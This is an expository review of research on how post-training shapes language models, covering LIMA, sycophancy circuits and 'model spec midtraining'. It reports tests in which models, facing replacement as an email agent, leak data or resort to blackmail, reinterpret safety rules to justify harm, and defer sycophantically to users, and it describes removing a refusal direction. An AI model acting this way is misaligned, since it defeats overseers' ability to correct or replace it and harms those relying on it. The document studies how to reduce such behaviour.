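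Suppose a user asks when the *Titanic* sank, and the reply can begin with only three tokens: "1912" (the correct year), "1915" (the year the *Lusitania* sank) and "Great" (as in "Great question!"). The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Large base | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Ratio | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.900 | 0.80 |
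| 1915 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.150 | 0.13 |
| Great | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.07 |

The small models don't distinguish between the two dates. Fine-tuning raised the probability of both by the same factor, so the large model's odds of six to one in favour of 1912 stay the same. Fine-tuning also taught the small model to skip the compliment, so the probability of "Great" falls from 0.30 to 0.07. The combined output therefore takes its date from the large model and its plainer opening from the small one.

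The calculation doesn't guarantee a clean separation of knowledge from behaviour, because the ratio reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, including facts. If fine-tuning had taught the small model the wrong date, so that its probabilities were 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the same calculation would raise "1915" from 0.10 to 0.33. How well the method separates the two in real models therefore has to be measured.

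### Larger pretraining or larger fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tried both combinations in three families of models. "Up-scaling" joined a large base model to small-scale fine-tuning, and "down-scaling" joined a small base model to large-scale fine-tuning. The small models all had 7 billion weights, and the largest base models had 65 billion (Llama 1), 70 billion (Llama 2) and 180 billion (Falcon). The models answered 256 everyday prompts from a dialogue dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each reply and measured its helpfulness by estimating the chance that it would completely satisfy a very critical user.

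Up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over the families and both sets of prompts, on a scale where the small fine-tuned model scores 0 and the large fine-tuned model scores 1. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling also brought smaller but consistent gains in helpfulness. This is unsurprising, since a critical user who notices a false statement won't be completely satisfied.

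The factuality scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, and the check on it was not very reassuring. Human annotators and GPT-4 both labelled 100 replies, and they agreed 61 per cent of the time on whether a reply contained any factual error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the replies, so random labels would have agreed with it about half the time. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them. They blame hurried annotators, which is plausible, but confidence in the scores then depends on the researchers' own labels for a small sample.

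The token probabilities show more directly where the large model contributes. Up-scaling hardly changed the small fine-tuned model's probabilities for most tokens in a reply, but it changed them a great deal for a few. In a reply about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, one of the large changes was at the number of calories. The small model supplied nearly all of the greeting, the warning that calories vary with size and the offer of further help. We would expect this pattern if the large model mostly supplied facts.

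Developers can also adjust behaviour without changing the base model. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 2 model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then blended the two log ratios in different proportions. As the proportions changed, the replies shifted smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness. Replacing the 7-billion-weight base model with the 70-billion one improved the available trade-offs between the two aims, again with no further training.

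This is good evidence that much of what fine-tuning teaches a small model carries over to a larger one that has stored more facts. But the experiment varied the size of the model at each stage and kept the training data the same. It therefore doesn't show the stronger claim in the superficial alignment hypothesis, that fine-tuning on different data would fail to add facts or abilities.

### LIMA's thousand examples

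Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) based the hypothesis in *LIMA* on experiments with a version of LLaMA with 65 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total: 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 examples they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. Crowd workers then compared replies to 300 prompts from this model, also called LIMA, and from other models. They judged LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent and Bard's in 58 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA's replies to those of a model trained from the same weights on 52,000 examples.

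Two smaller experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis. When Zhou and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight model up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its replies did not improve. Examples filtered for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale, compared with the same number of unfiltered ones. The other experiment tested LIMA on long conversations, which its original 1,000 examples did not include, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 30 conversations added, it failed in 1 of 46, and its share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty examples are unlikely to have taught the model what a conversation is, so it had probably learned most of that from its documents.

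None of these results measures knowledge, however, because they come from people comparing replies, and people can prefer a pleasant reply that is wrong. In one sample conversation, LIMA describes Neil Armstrong taking the first step on the Moon, but when later asked to imagine the landing in more detail, it has Buzz Aldrin step out before him. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the thousand examples could have taught the model something new. They showed that a little fine-tuning is enough for good conversation, but not that fine-tuning adds almost nothing else.

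LIMA was also less reliable than the commercial models. Its training data included 13 examples of declining some or all of a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit, as when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food.

### More examples, better answers

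Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preferences with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that take two steps to answer. Their training sets ranged from 100 examples up to 10,000, or to the end of the available data. Performance *P* kept rising with the number of examples *D*, and roughly followed a power law:

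$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

For example, if *b* were 5, doubling the examples would multiply the score by about 1.15. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but the curves, unlike LIMA's ratings, had not levelled off.

Raghavendra and colleagues also showed how misleading those ratings can be. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand training examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the replies under the original LIMA study's instructions, preferred the LIMA version in 84.4 per cent of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24 per cent. The ratings agreed better with accuracy on two-step questions, where the version trained on such questions was both more accurate and more often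 preferred.

Format could explain part of the 32-point gap in mathematics, because the mathematics version had learned to break a problem into smaller questions and mark its final answer, and the LIMA version hadn't. To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the errors of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all the examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more training examples.

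They take this as evidence that models gain abilities in post-training, though they allow that the models may instead learn to apply abilities they already had. The error counts fit both explanations, because a model that has read thousands of worked solutions might still need several hundred more before it uses the same method reliably. The result is nevertheless strong evidence against the corollary that a small set of examples is enough. The pattern also held on GSM1k, a newer test meant to expose models that had seen the GSM8K questions in advance.

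### Facts from after the training data ended

A test with new facts addresses the claim about knowledge more directly. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends, such as Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" being the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. For this event, the direct question is who had the most streamed song, and the two-step question is who that artist's father is. The researchers compared the base model with a version trained on two-step questions about older facts.

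| Source of the news | Base, direct | Practised, direct | Base, two-step | Practised, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Further training on the events as plain text | 35% | 34% | 16% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| The event supplied in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts that couldn't have been in the base model's training data. The scores on direct questions overstate how well the models learned these facts, because the models were trained on those same questions. The two-step questions are a better test, and fine-tuning raised the base model's score on them by 25 points.

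Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice also makes a model better at absorbing new facts, but their scores support this less than they seem to. On two-step questions, the practised model led by 15 points before either model had learned any news and by 18 points afterwards. With 100 questions, that 3-point difference is too small to be meaningful. On direct questions, the practised model led by 24 points at the start, although its practice contained no news, so practice must have helped it to guess, or to retrieve facts that were already in its pretraining data.

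Practice also didn't help much when the events came as plain text, at least on direct questions, where the two models finished level. Jiang and colleagues' smaller model had likewise gained little from practice questions without the matching articles. On two-step questions, though, the practised model gained 12 points and the other gained 4. Practice helped most when the event was in the prompt, where the model can use the text it is given and doesn't need to store anything.

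### The length of the adapting program

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied to objections like this one by redefining the hypothesis in terms of program length. They wrote each way of adapting a model as a Python script containing all the examples, prompts or extra weights it needs, and measured the script's length. The script can use the model to compress its own text, so predictable wording adds almost nothing to the length, and most of it comes from text the model predicts poorly.

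Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, none of the three base models solved more than 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about ninety words of uncompressed text) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 per cent. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. About 500 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic or French, so the abilities must already have been in the weights.

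The reply to Raghavendra and colleagues is that the new definition includes a target score. A short program may reach a good score on a task even if the best possible score needs a far longer one. The large Olmo model reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Under this definition, the hypothesis would predict steady gains from more examples.

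This answers the objection only in part. It shows that the two sets of results are compatible, and that rising curves don't prove the base model lacked an ability. But it gives up the original, disputed claim that post-training does little more than choose a format. The new version allows post-training to add a great deal at the top of the scale, and doesn't require the addition to be a matter of style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for an adaptation to count as superficial, so no single curve could refute the hypothesis.

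The measure is more useful for distinguishing old facts from new ones, although the experiments didn't test this. A birth date drawn from 67,200 equally likely dates takes 16 bits to specify, and training on other text doesn't reduce that number. The birth dates of the 100,000 invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would therefore need about 200 kilobytes, not counting names. Mathematics, translation and instruction-following depend on few facts of this kind, so short programs for those tasks don't show that a developer could add an encyclopaedia with an equally short program.

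Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The best score they could reach with SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval, the test of following instructions. They needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly a complete new set of weights, to get the best mathematics score from the pretrained version. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no improvement for either SmolLM3 or the smaller Olmo model.

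These lengths are upper limits. No procedure can guarantee finding the shortest program, so one much shorter than 6.2 gigabytes may exist. The post-training data for both models included the training sets of both tests, so some of the difference may come from practice on those tests, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two further tasks to check for this.

### Where post-training changes the weights

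All of these tests measure a model's output. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, instead compared the internal activations of base and post-trained models. They studied facts, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To find where a model holds a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. They recorded its activations on the true statement and copied them, one at a time, into its processing of the false one. If a copied activation pushes the answer from "false" towards "true", the model was carrying the fact at that layer and token. Nearly all the activations that had this effect were at the city, the country or the last token of the prompt.

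The maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For seven sets of statements, the correlation between Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions was between 0.98 and 0.998. Another fine-tuned version of the model, whose training data supplied one of the sets, gave similar results. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero, which makes high correlations somewhat easier to get because the two maps then agree wherever both have low values. A few positions still differed by up to half the scale.

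Post-training affects how a model represents facts, even if it leaves them in the same place. When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the post-trained one, the fact nearly always transferred, but in the other direction it often didn't. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues averaged the activations on true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

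$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to treat the statement as true. The directions from the base and post-trained models were very similar. Using the base model's direction to classify statements inside the instruction-tuned Llama gave accuracy within 4 points of the tuned model's own direction on six sets of statements. Adding either direction to the activations was about equally effective at changing the tuned model's verdicts.

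Refusal was different. Du and colleagues used the same method to find a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They removed this direction from the instruction-tuned Llama's activations on new harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
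|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model, whose refusals must therefore rely on something that post-training built or greatly altered. But the base model already refused 21 per cent of the harmful requests. When the model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, though removing the direction had no effect on its refusals of harmful ones. Some early form of refusal seems to survive the first stage of post-training and matter much less by the end.

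The comparison of confidence was less conclusive. Post-trained models assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do, and are often overconfident. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that raise or lower the model's confidence without changing how it ranks its predictions. Largely the same neurons did this before and after post-training, with similar strengths, so they don't explain the change in confidence, and Du and colleagues leave its cause open.

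Truth and refusal illustrate the contrast between knowledge and behaviour clearly, but the tests behind it are narrow. Labelling a short statement true or false differs from telling the truth in conversation, where a model may give a wrong answer even though it has stored the right one.

### Retrieving an answer and deferring to the user

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They took science and medicine questions from MMLU that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly even when they rearranged the options. Then they added a sentence in which the user states a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For about a third of the questions, at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer.

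Chen and colleagues traced the change through attention heads, the small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They copied the output of one head at a time from a prompt without the opinion into the same prompt with it. Two groups of heads mattered. From layer 17 onwards, some heads retrieve the answer the model is about to give. Several layers earlier, others pass on the user's opinion, which biases the retrieval. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. This also changed the model's answer, but only the later heads were involved.

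Because of this separation, they could weaken the behaviour with little loss of knowledge. When they replaced the outputs of the four most influential opinion heads with those from the prompt without an opinion, the model agreed with the user on only 13.5 per cent of the questions on which it had previously given way. Switching off one opinion head, a cruder change, restored the right answer for up to 44 per cent of these questions. When the user gave no opinion, switching off a single head never lowered accuracy by more than 6 points.

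Chen and colleagues then looked for the same heads in the base model. Nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both versions, and their average effects were 0.118 and 0.117. An effect of 1 would mean that copying one head's output fully restored the original answer. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also shared, but the ten that were strongest in the instruction-tuned version had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Post-training left the effect of the retrieval heads nearly unchanged and more than doubled that of these opinion heads.

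The doubling is probably slightly overestimated. Picking the ten heads with the largest effects in one version favours that version, since some will have ranked highly by chance. Across all the early heads, the effects were about 1.33 times as large after post-training, compared with 1.01 times for the later heads, so the two groups still differ.

"I believe" has no settled meaning for a model that hasn't learned which speaker is the user, so for this comparison Chen and colleagues inserted a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", in the prompts for both versions. It makes sense for such a sentence to influence a base model, because a document that gives an answer will usually give the same one again a line later. Post-training may have strengthened this tendency to keep a text consistent into deference to the user. However, only the instruction-tuned version's prompt was in a chat template,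 so some of the difference could come from the template.

The opinion heads had a similar role when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, and when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing an option. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", they mattered much less, and the model relied on a largely different set of heads, some of which appear to suppress its original answer. Chen and colleagues found the same general division between opinion and retrieval in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though the opinion was spread over more heads. They compared a base model with its post-trained version only for Llama, and only for opinions that name an answer.

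## Reading about values before learning to converse

Post-training teaches refusals and other behaviour mostly through example conversations, which usually don't show why the assistant acted as it did. If an assistant declines to open a colleague's private email, it may be protecting privacy, obeying a company rule or avoiding work. A model trained on that reply could learn any of these reasons and apply it in new situations. Developers do describe in writing how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models.

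Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether it helps a model to read about such a document before it trains on the conversations. They work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their method starts with a large, varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec. The model learns to predict these as ordinary text, without user or assistant turns, and only then goes on to fine-tuning. (The next section covers similar text inserted during pretraining.)

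### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a deliberately trivial case. They wrote conversations in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. That preference could reflect a general preference for cheap and accessible things, a fondness for American culture, or no wider value at all.

They then wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. After that, they trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

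On test questions about subjects other than cheese, the model that had read about affordability tended to prefer the cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other tended to take pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but trained on general instructions, without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. So the conversations seem to have strengthened a value that they never mentioned.

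Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and looked more closely at that last step. Documents in praise of America may make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever trains on cheese. To separate this spillover from a real interaction, they calculated

$$I = T(D, C) - T(\text{no } D, C) - T(D, \text{no } C) + T(\text{no } D, \text{no } C)$$

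where *T* measures how strongly the model shows the value, *D* stands for the documents and *C* for the cheese conversations. *I* is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the cheese conversations follow them.

In twelve comparisons (six models on two values), *I* was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama's *I* was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, but Mistral Nemo's was 0.01 and 0.20. Baines and colleagues call the effect small and inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because they had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, and they trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs four times. Still, the evidence for the spillover is much better than the evidence that a few opinions about cheese bring out a whole value system.

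### An email agent that discovers its replacement

In Li and colleagues' more serious test, the model acts as a company's email agent. It learns from the messages it reads that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The training conversations were much simpler. Each had a single user message, and none involved tools or a threat that the model had to discover.

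The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations about the spec | 68% | 54% |
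| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with written-out reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also worked when the conversations contained no reasoning, and this combination did better than reasoning conversations alone on both models. Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models and measured 3 per cent for the best Qwen2.5 version and 11 per cent for the best Qwen3 version, so the main result holds up.

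Li and colleagues then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a comparable result. Qwen3 needed a tenth as many if the conversations included reasoning and a sixtieth if they didn't. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, which a developer must also generate and train on. With enough reasoning conversations, Qwen3 trained without the documents eventually caught up with the version trained on both. Both came close to zero misalignment, where the test can no longer show a difference between them. Li and colleagues concede that the benefit may not last through extensive reasoning training. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during that kind of training.

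Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but the explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the sub-rules and 2 per cent with the explanations.

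### The dispatch clerk

In the email test, the documents and the conversations were consistent with each other. Baines and colleagues wanted to know what happens when they conflict, or when the conversations cover only part of what the documents describe. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews, and gave the clerk two possible motives.

The first motive is to follow a charter. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any speciality the run requires. Among qualified crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. If crews tie, the clerk compares the days since their last job, then how often they have deferred that quarter, then their rank in a registry. The clerk does not consider cost. The second motive is profit, which means choosing the crew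 with the lowest total quote.

In one training example, the clerk has to fill run R328, which needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. Kest has a skill of 5, while the other four crews have a skill of 2 or 3, so the charter requires Kest. Kest's fees also add up to the lowest quote, at 405 coins, with the next crew at 510. The one-line reply assigns the run to Kest, and a model can learn to produce it either to follow the charter or to get the lowest price.

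Baines and colleagues generated 8,192 examples of this ambiguous kind. Before using them, they trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control on general text only. The documents included memos, logbooks and incident reports. The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with 110 billion weights, and 47.5 million tokens of documents, repeated four times for a total of 190 million. After the documents and before the dispatch examples, they also trained all the models on general conversation.

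In each test case, following the charter meant choosing a different crew from the one with the lowest quote. The table gives the share of runs each model assigned according to the charter.

| Documents read first | All 8,192 examples ambiguous | 164 replaced, favouring profit | 164 replaced, favouring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
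| General text only | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The results in the first column support the idea behind the cheese experiment far more strongly than that experiment did. After training on the same dispatch examples, one model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, depending on what each had read. Reading alone was not enough, because the charter model followed the charter in only 33 per cent of cases before it was trained on the examples. It scored this low partly because it often picked a crew that fitted neither motive or gave an answer that the marking program couldn't read.

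### 164 examples

The second column shows that later training easily undid this effect. Replacing 2 per cent of the examples with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice cut charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent. Using five times as many tokens of charter documents raised that figure by only 4 points. When all the examples were ambiguous, the charter documents raised the score from 22 to 65 per cent for a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, and from 43 to 75 per cent for one with 27 billion. After the replacement, the two models scored 9 and 5 per cent, about the same as their controls. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, even before the replacement.

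Baines and colleagues give three inconsistent figures for the size of the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The first can't be right, because the 164 examples are each 300 to 1,200 tokens long and so total at least 49,200. Either of the others is possible, so the number of examples is the safer measure. The loss covers only the clerk's reply, which makes up about 2 per cent of an example, so the model trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of conflicting replies on each pass.

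Comparing that number with 190 million exaggerates how fragile the effect of the reading was. The 164 examples are the only ones in this stage that distinguish the two motives, and they all favour profit. The other 8,028 fit both motives, so they do nothing to discourage a switch to the cheapest crew. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets every training example right, while one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong. The 164 are also in exactly the same format as the test. Results from the control, which had no earlier preference, show how informative such examples are: 164 of them took it down to 5 per cent or up to 77, depending on which motive they favoured.

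In a fairer test of the documents, a tenth of the conversations favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit, so the conversations favoured neither overall. Most of the documents' effect disappeared here too.

The preference for profit was somewhat harder to train out. Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew in 46 per cent of cases and the charter's crew in 38 per cent. After the same examples, the control chose the cheapest crew in only 9 per cent. This was the study's only clear case of resistance, and it comes from a single training run.

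The charter motive may not have vanished completely either. The charter's choice of crew cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When Baines and colleagues varied this difference, the model trained on ambiguous examples followed the charter at a steady rate regardless of the price. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model abandoned the charter much more often when its choice cost more.

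### Stating a rule and following it

Baines and colleagues also questioned the two charter models, the one trained only on ambiguous examples and the one with 164 conflicting examples, about what they knew and preferred. They gave the models a multiple-choice quiz on each clause of the charter, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give an order to the supplier whose turn it is under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two models were about equal in how well they knew the charter, how fully they recited it, and how likely they were to prefer rules to profit. Yet one followed the charter in 90 per cent of the test cases and the other in 13 per cent, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from talking to them.

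The conflicting examples must have changed which of two available procedures the model used. The difficulty of applying stored rules can't be the main explanation, because the first charter model applied them 90 per cent of the time in the same one-line format. Storing a rule and applying it are still different tasks, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recall birth months without being able to reason about them. A dispatch clerk that answers in one line has to recall several rules and compare five crews without writing anything down.

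In tests on versions of the 27-billion-weight Gemma model that had read the charter documents, listing the charter's rules in the prompt still significantly improved how well the models followed it. Telling them to follow the charter by name made no significant difference. The models could evidently apply rules given in the prompt, but they could not reliably use the rules they had read when given only the charter's name.

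### Rules without demonstrations

The main hope for this method is that reading will teach a model what to do in situations that no conversation demonstrates. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the number of deferrals, out of the fine-tuning examples. Every example now followed the charter in a case where a different choice would have been more profitable, but those two clauses never decided the outcome.

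Even the control learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the documents were unnecessary for those. When one of the other two clauses decided the case, the control based on GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 19 per cent of the time and the charter model 53 per cent. For the 27-billion-weight Gemma, the figures were 26 and 37 per cent. The documents therefore helped, but the models still got roughly half or more of these cases wrong. Fine-tuning probably weakened the documents' effect, since a model could answer all 8,192 examples correctly while ignoring the columns for weekly runs and deferrals.

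Some of that help came from demonstrations in the documents. About half the charter documents worked through a particular case, with named crews and figures, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with an equal quantity of description, the gain shrank in both models. They give the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether these are the shares lost or kept. A separate experiment on the 12-billion-weight Gemma, with ambiguous fine-tuning, is easier to interpret. Charter-following was 37 per cent with all worked cases removed, 65 per cent with them included, and 22 per cent for the control. Description alone preserved about a third of the benefit.

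In another experiment, the models read documents about "Python 4", an invented dialect of Python. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Four others, such as writing AND in capitals, appeared only in the documents. After 1,024 fine-tuning examples, the GLM model's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 per cent, while its use of the others fell from 75 to 50 per cent. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 48 to 9 per cent. None of the example programs used these rules, so the models may have learned to avoid them. Consistent with this, the models often used workarounds to solve problems that called for one of the undemonstrated rules.

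### Reinforcement learning

All these experiments used imitation for the last stage. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which required a model that already reasoned well. They trained the 26-billion-weight Gemma 4 base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version.

After imitation training on ambiguous examples, the version with the charter documents followed the charter in 40 per cent of cases, and the control did so in 20 per cent. (The paper's text gives the increase as 34 per cent, which doesn't match its results table.) After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks, without written-out reasoning, the gap was only 8 percentage points, and both versions usually chose the cheapest crew. This may be partly because reinforcement learning strengthens choices a model already makes, and this model slightly favoured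 the cheapest crew before any dispatch training.

With reasoning switched on, the documents gave a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The gap between stating the rules and following them was visible in the reasoning within a single answer. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

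### Gemini and Claude

Developers have also applied the method to commercial models, with partly similar results. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of desirable traits. The team wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini already had the traits, and separately generated conversations in which it displayed them. They then tested the model in situations unlike the training conversations. In one, it acted as a therapist to a client who tried to make it confirm his delusions. In another, an auditor spent five turns trying to get it to act against the traits.

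Training on the conversations improved results on every safety test to some degree. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations. But the team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts severely damaged the model's general abilities. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about its values. Early versions could already list the traits but didn't yet reliably show them in conversation.

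A model can also learn the wrong lesson from reasonable examples. The team wanted its model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and every training example showed it doing so appropriately. But the model began to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that documents explaining how to weigh traits against one another, and when to set one aside, help prevent this, but it didn't test their effect separately.

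*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests much like the email scenario. The researchers concluded that safety training had covered ordinary chat but hardly any tasks with tools, so in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters, much of it probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

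Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with conversations by turning each set of documents about the constitution into chats, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with lightly reworded text from the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution's content better and invented fewer answers. The difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models hallucinate more after learning unknown facts from question-answer pairs.

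Training on a large set of such documents, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had absorbed its content as well as memorised it. But these models were also trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more documents could have independently improved recall and reduced blackmail.

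Conversations can also teach a model reasons for behaving well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the test reduced its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient set, 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas, reduced it to about 1 per cent. Reading documents is one way to teach a model why it should behave well, but these results don't show that it is the best way.

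In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning and seemed to combine well with it. But models, including Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. They had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

### Ambiguity and conflict

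What the later training rewarded may help explain why Anthropic's results differ from the dispatch results. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which is consistent with the constitution. The dispatch tasks either rewarded following the charter and choosing the lowest price equally, or included examples that favoured only the lowest price. When a model's training conversations fit several explanations, documents seem to strongly influence which one it adopts. They seem to have much less influence once some conversations contradict that explanation.

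In an intermediate case, Baines and colleagues repeated the email experiment but replaced some of the good conversations with bad ones.

| Share of conversations that oppose the spec | Qwen2.5, conversations only | Qwen2.5, documents first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% misaligned | 6% misaligned |
| 2% | 65% misaligned | 31% misaligned |
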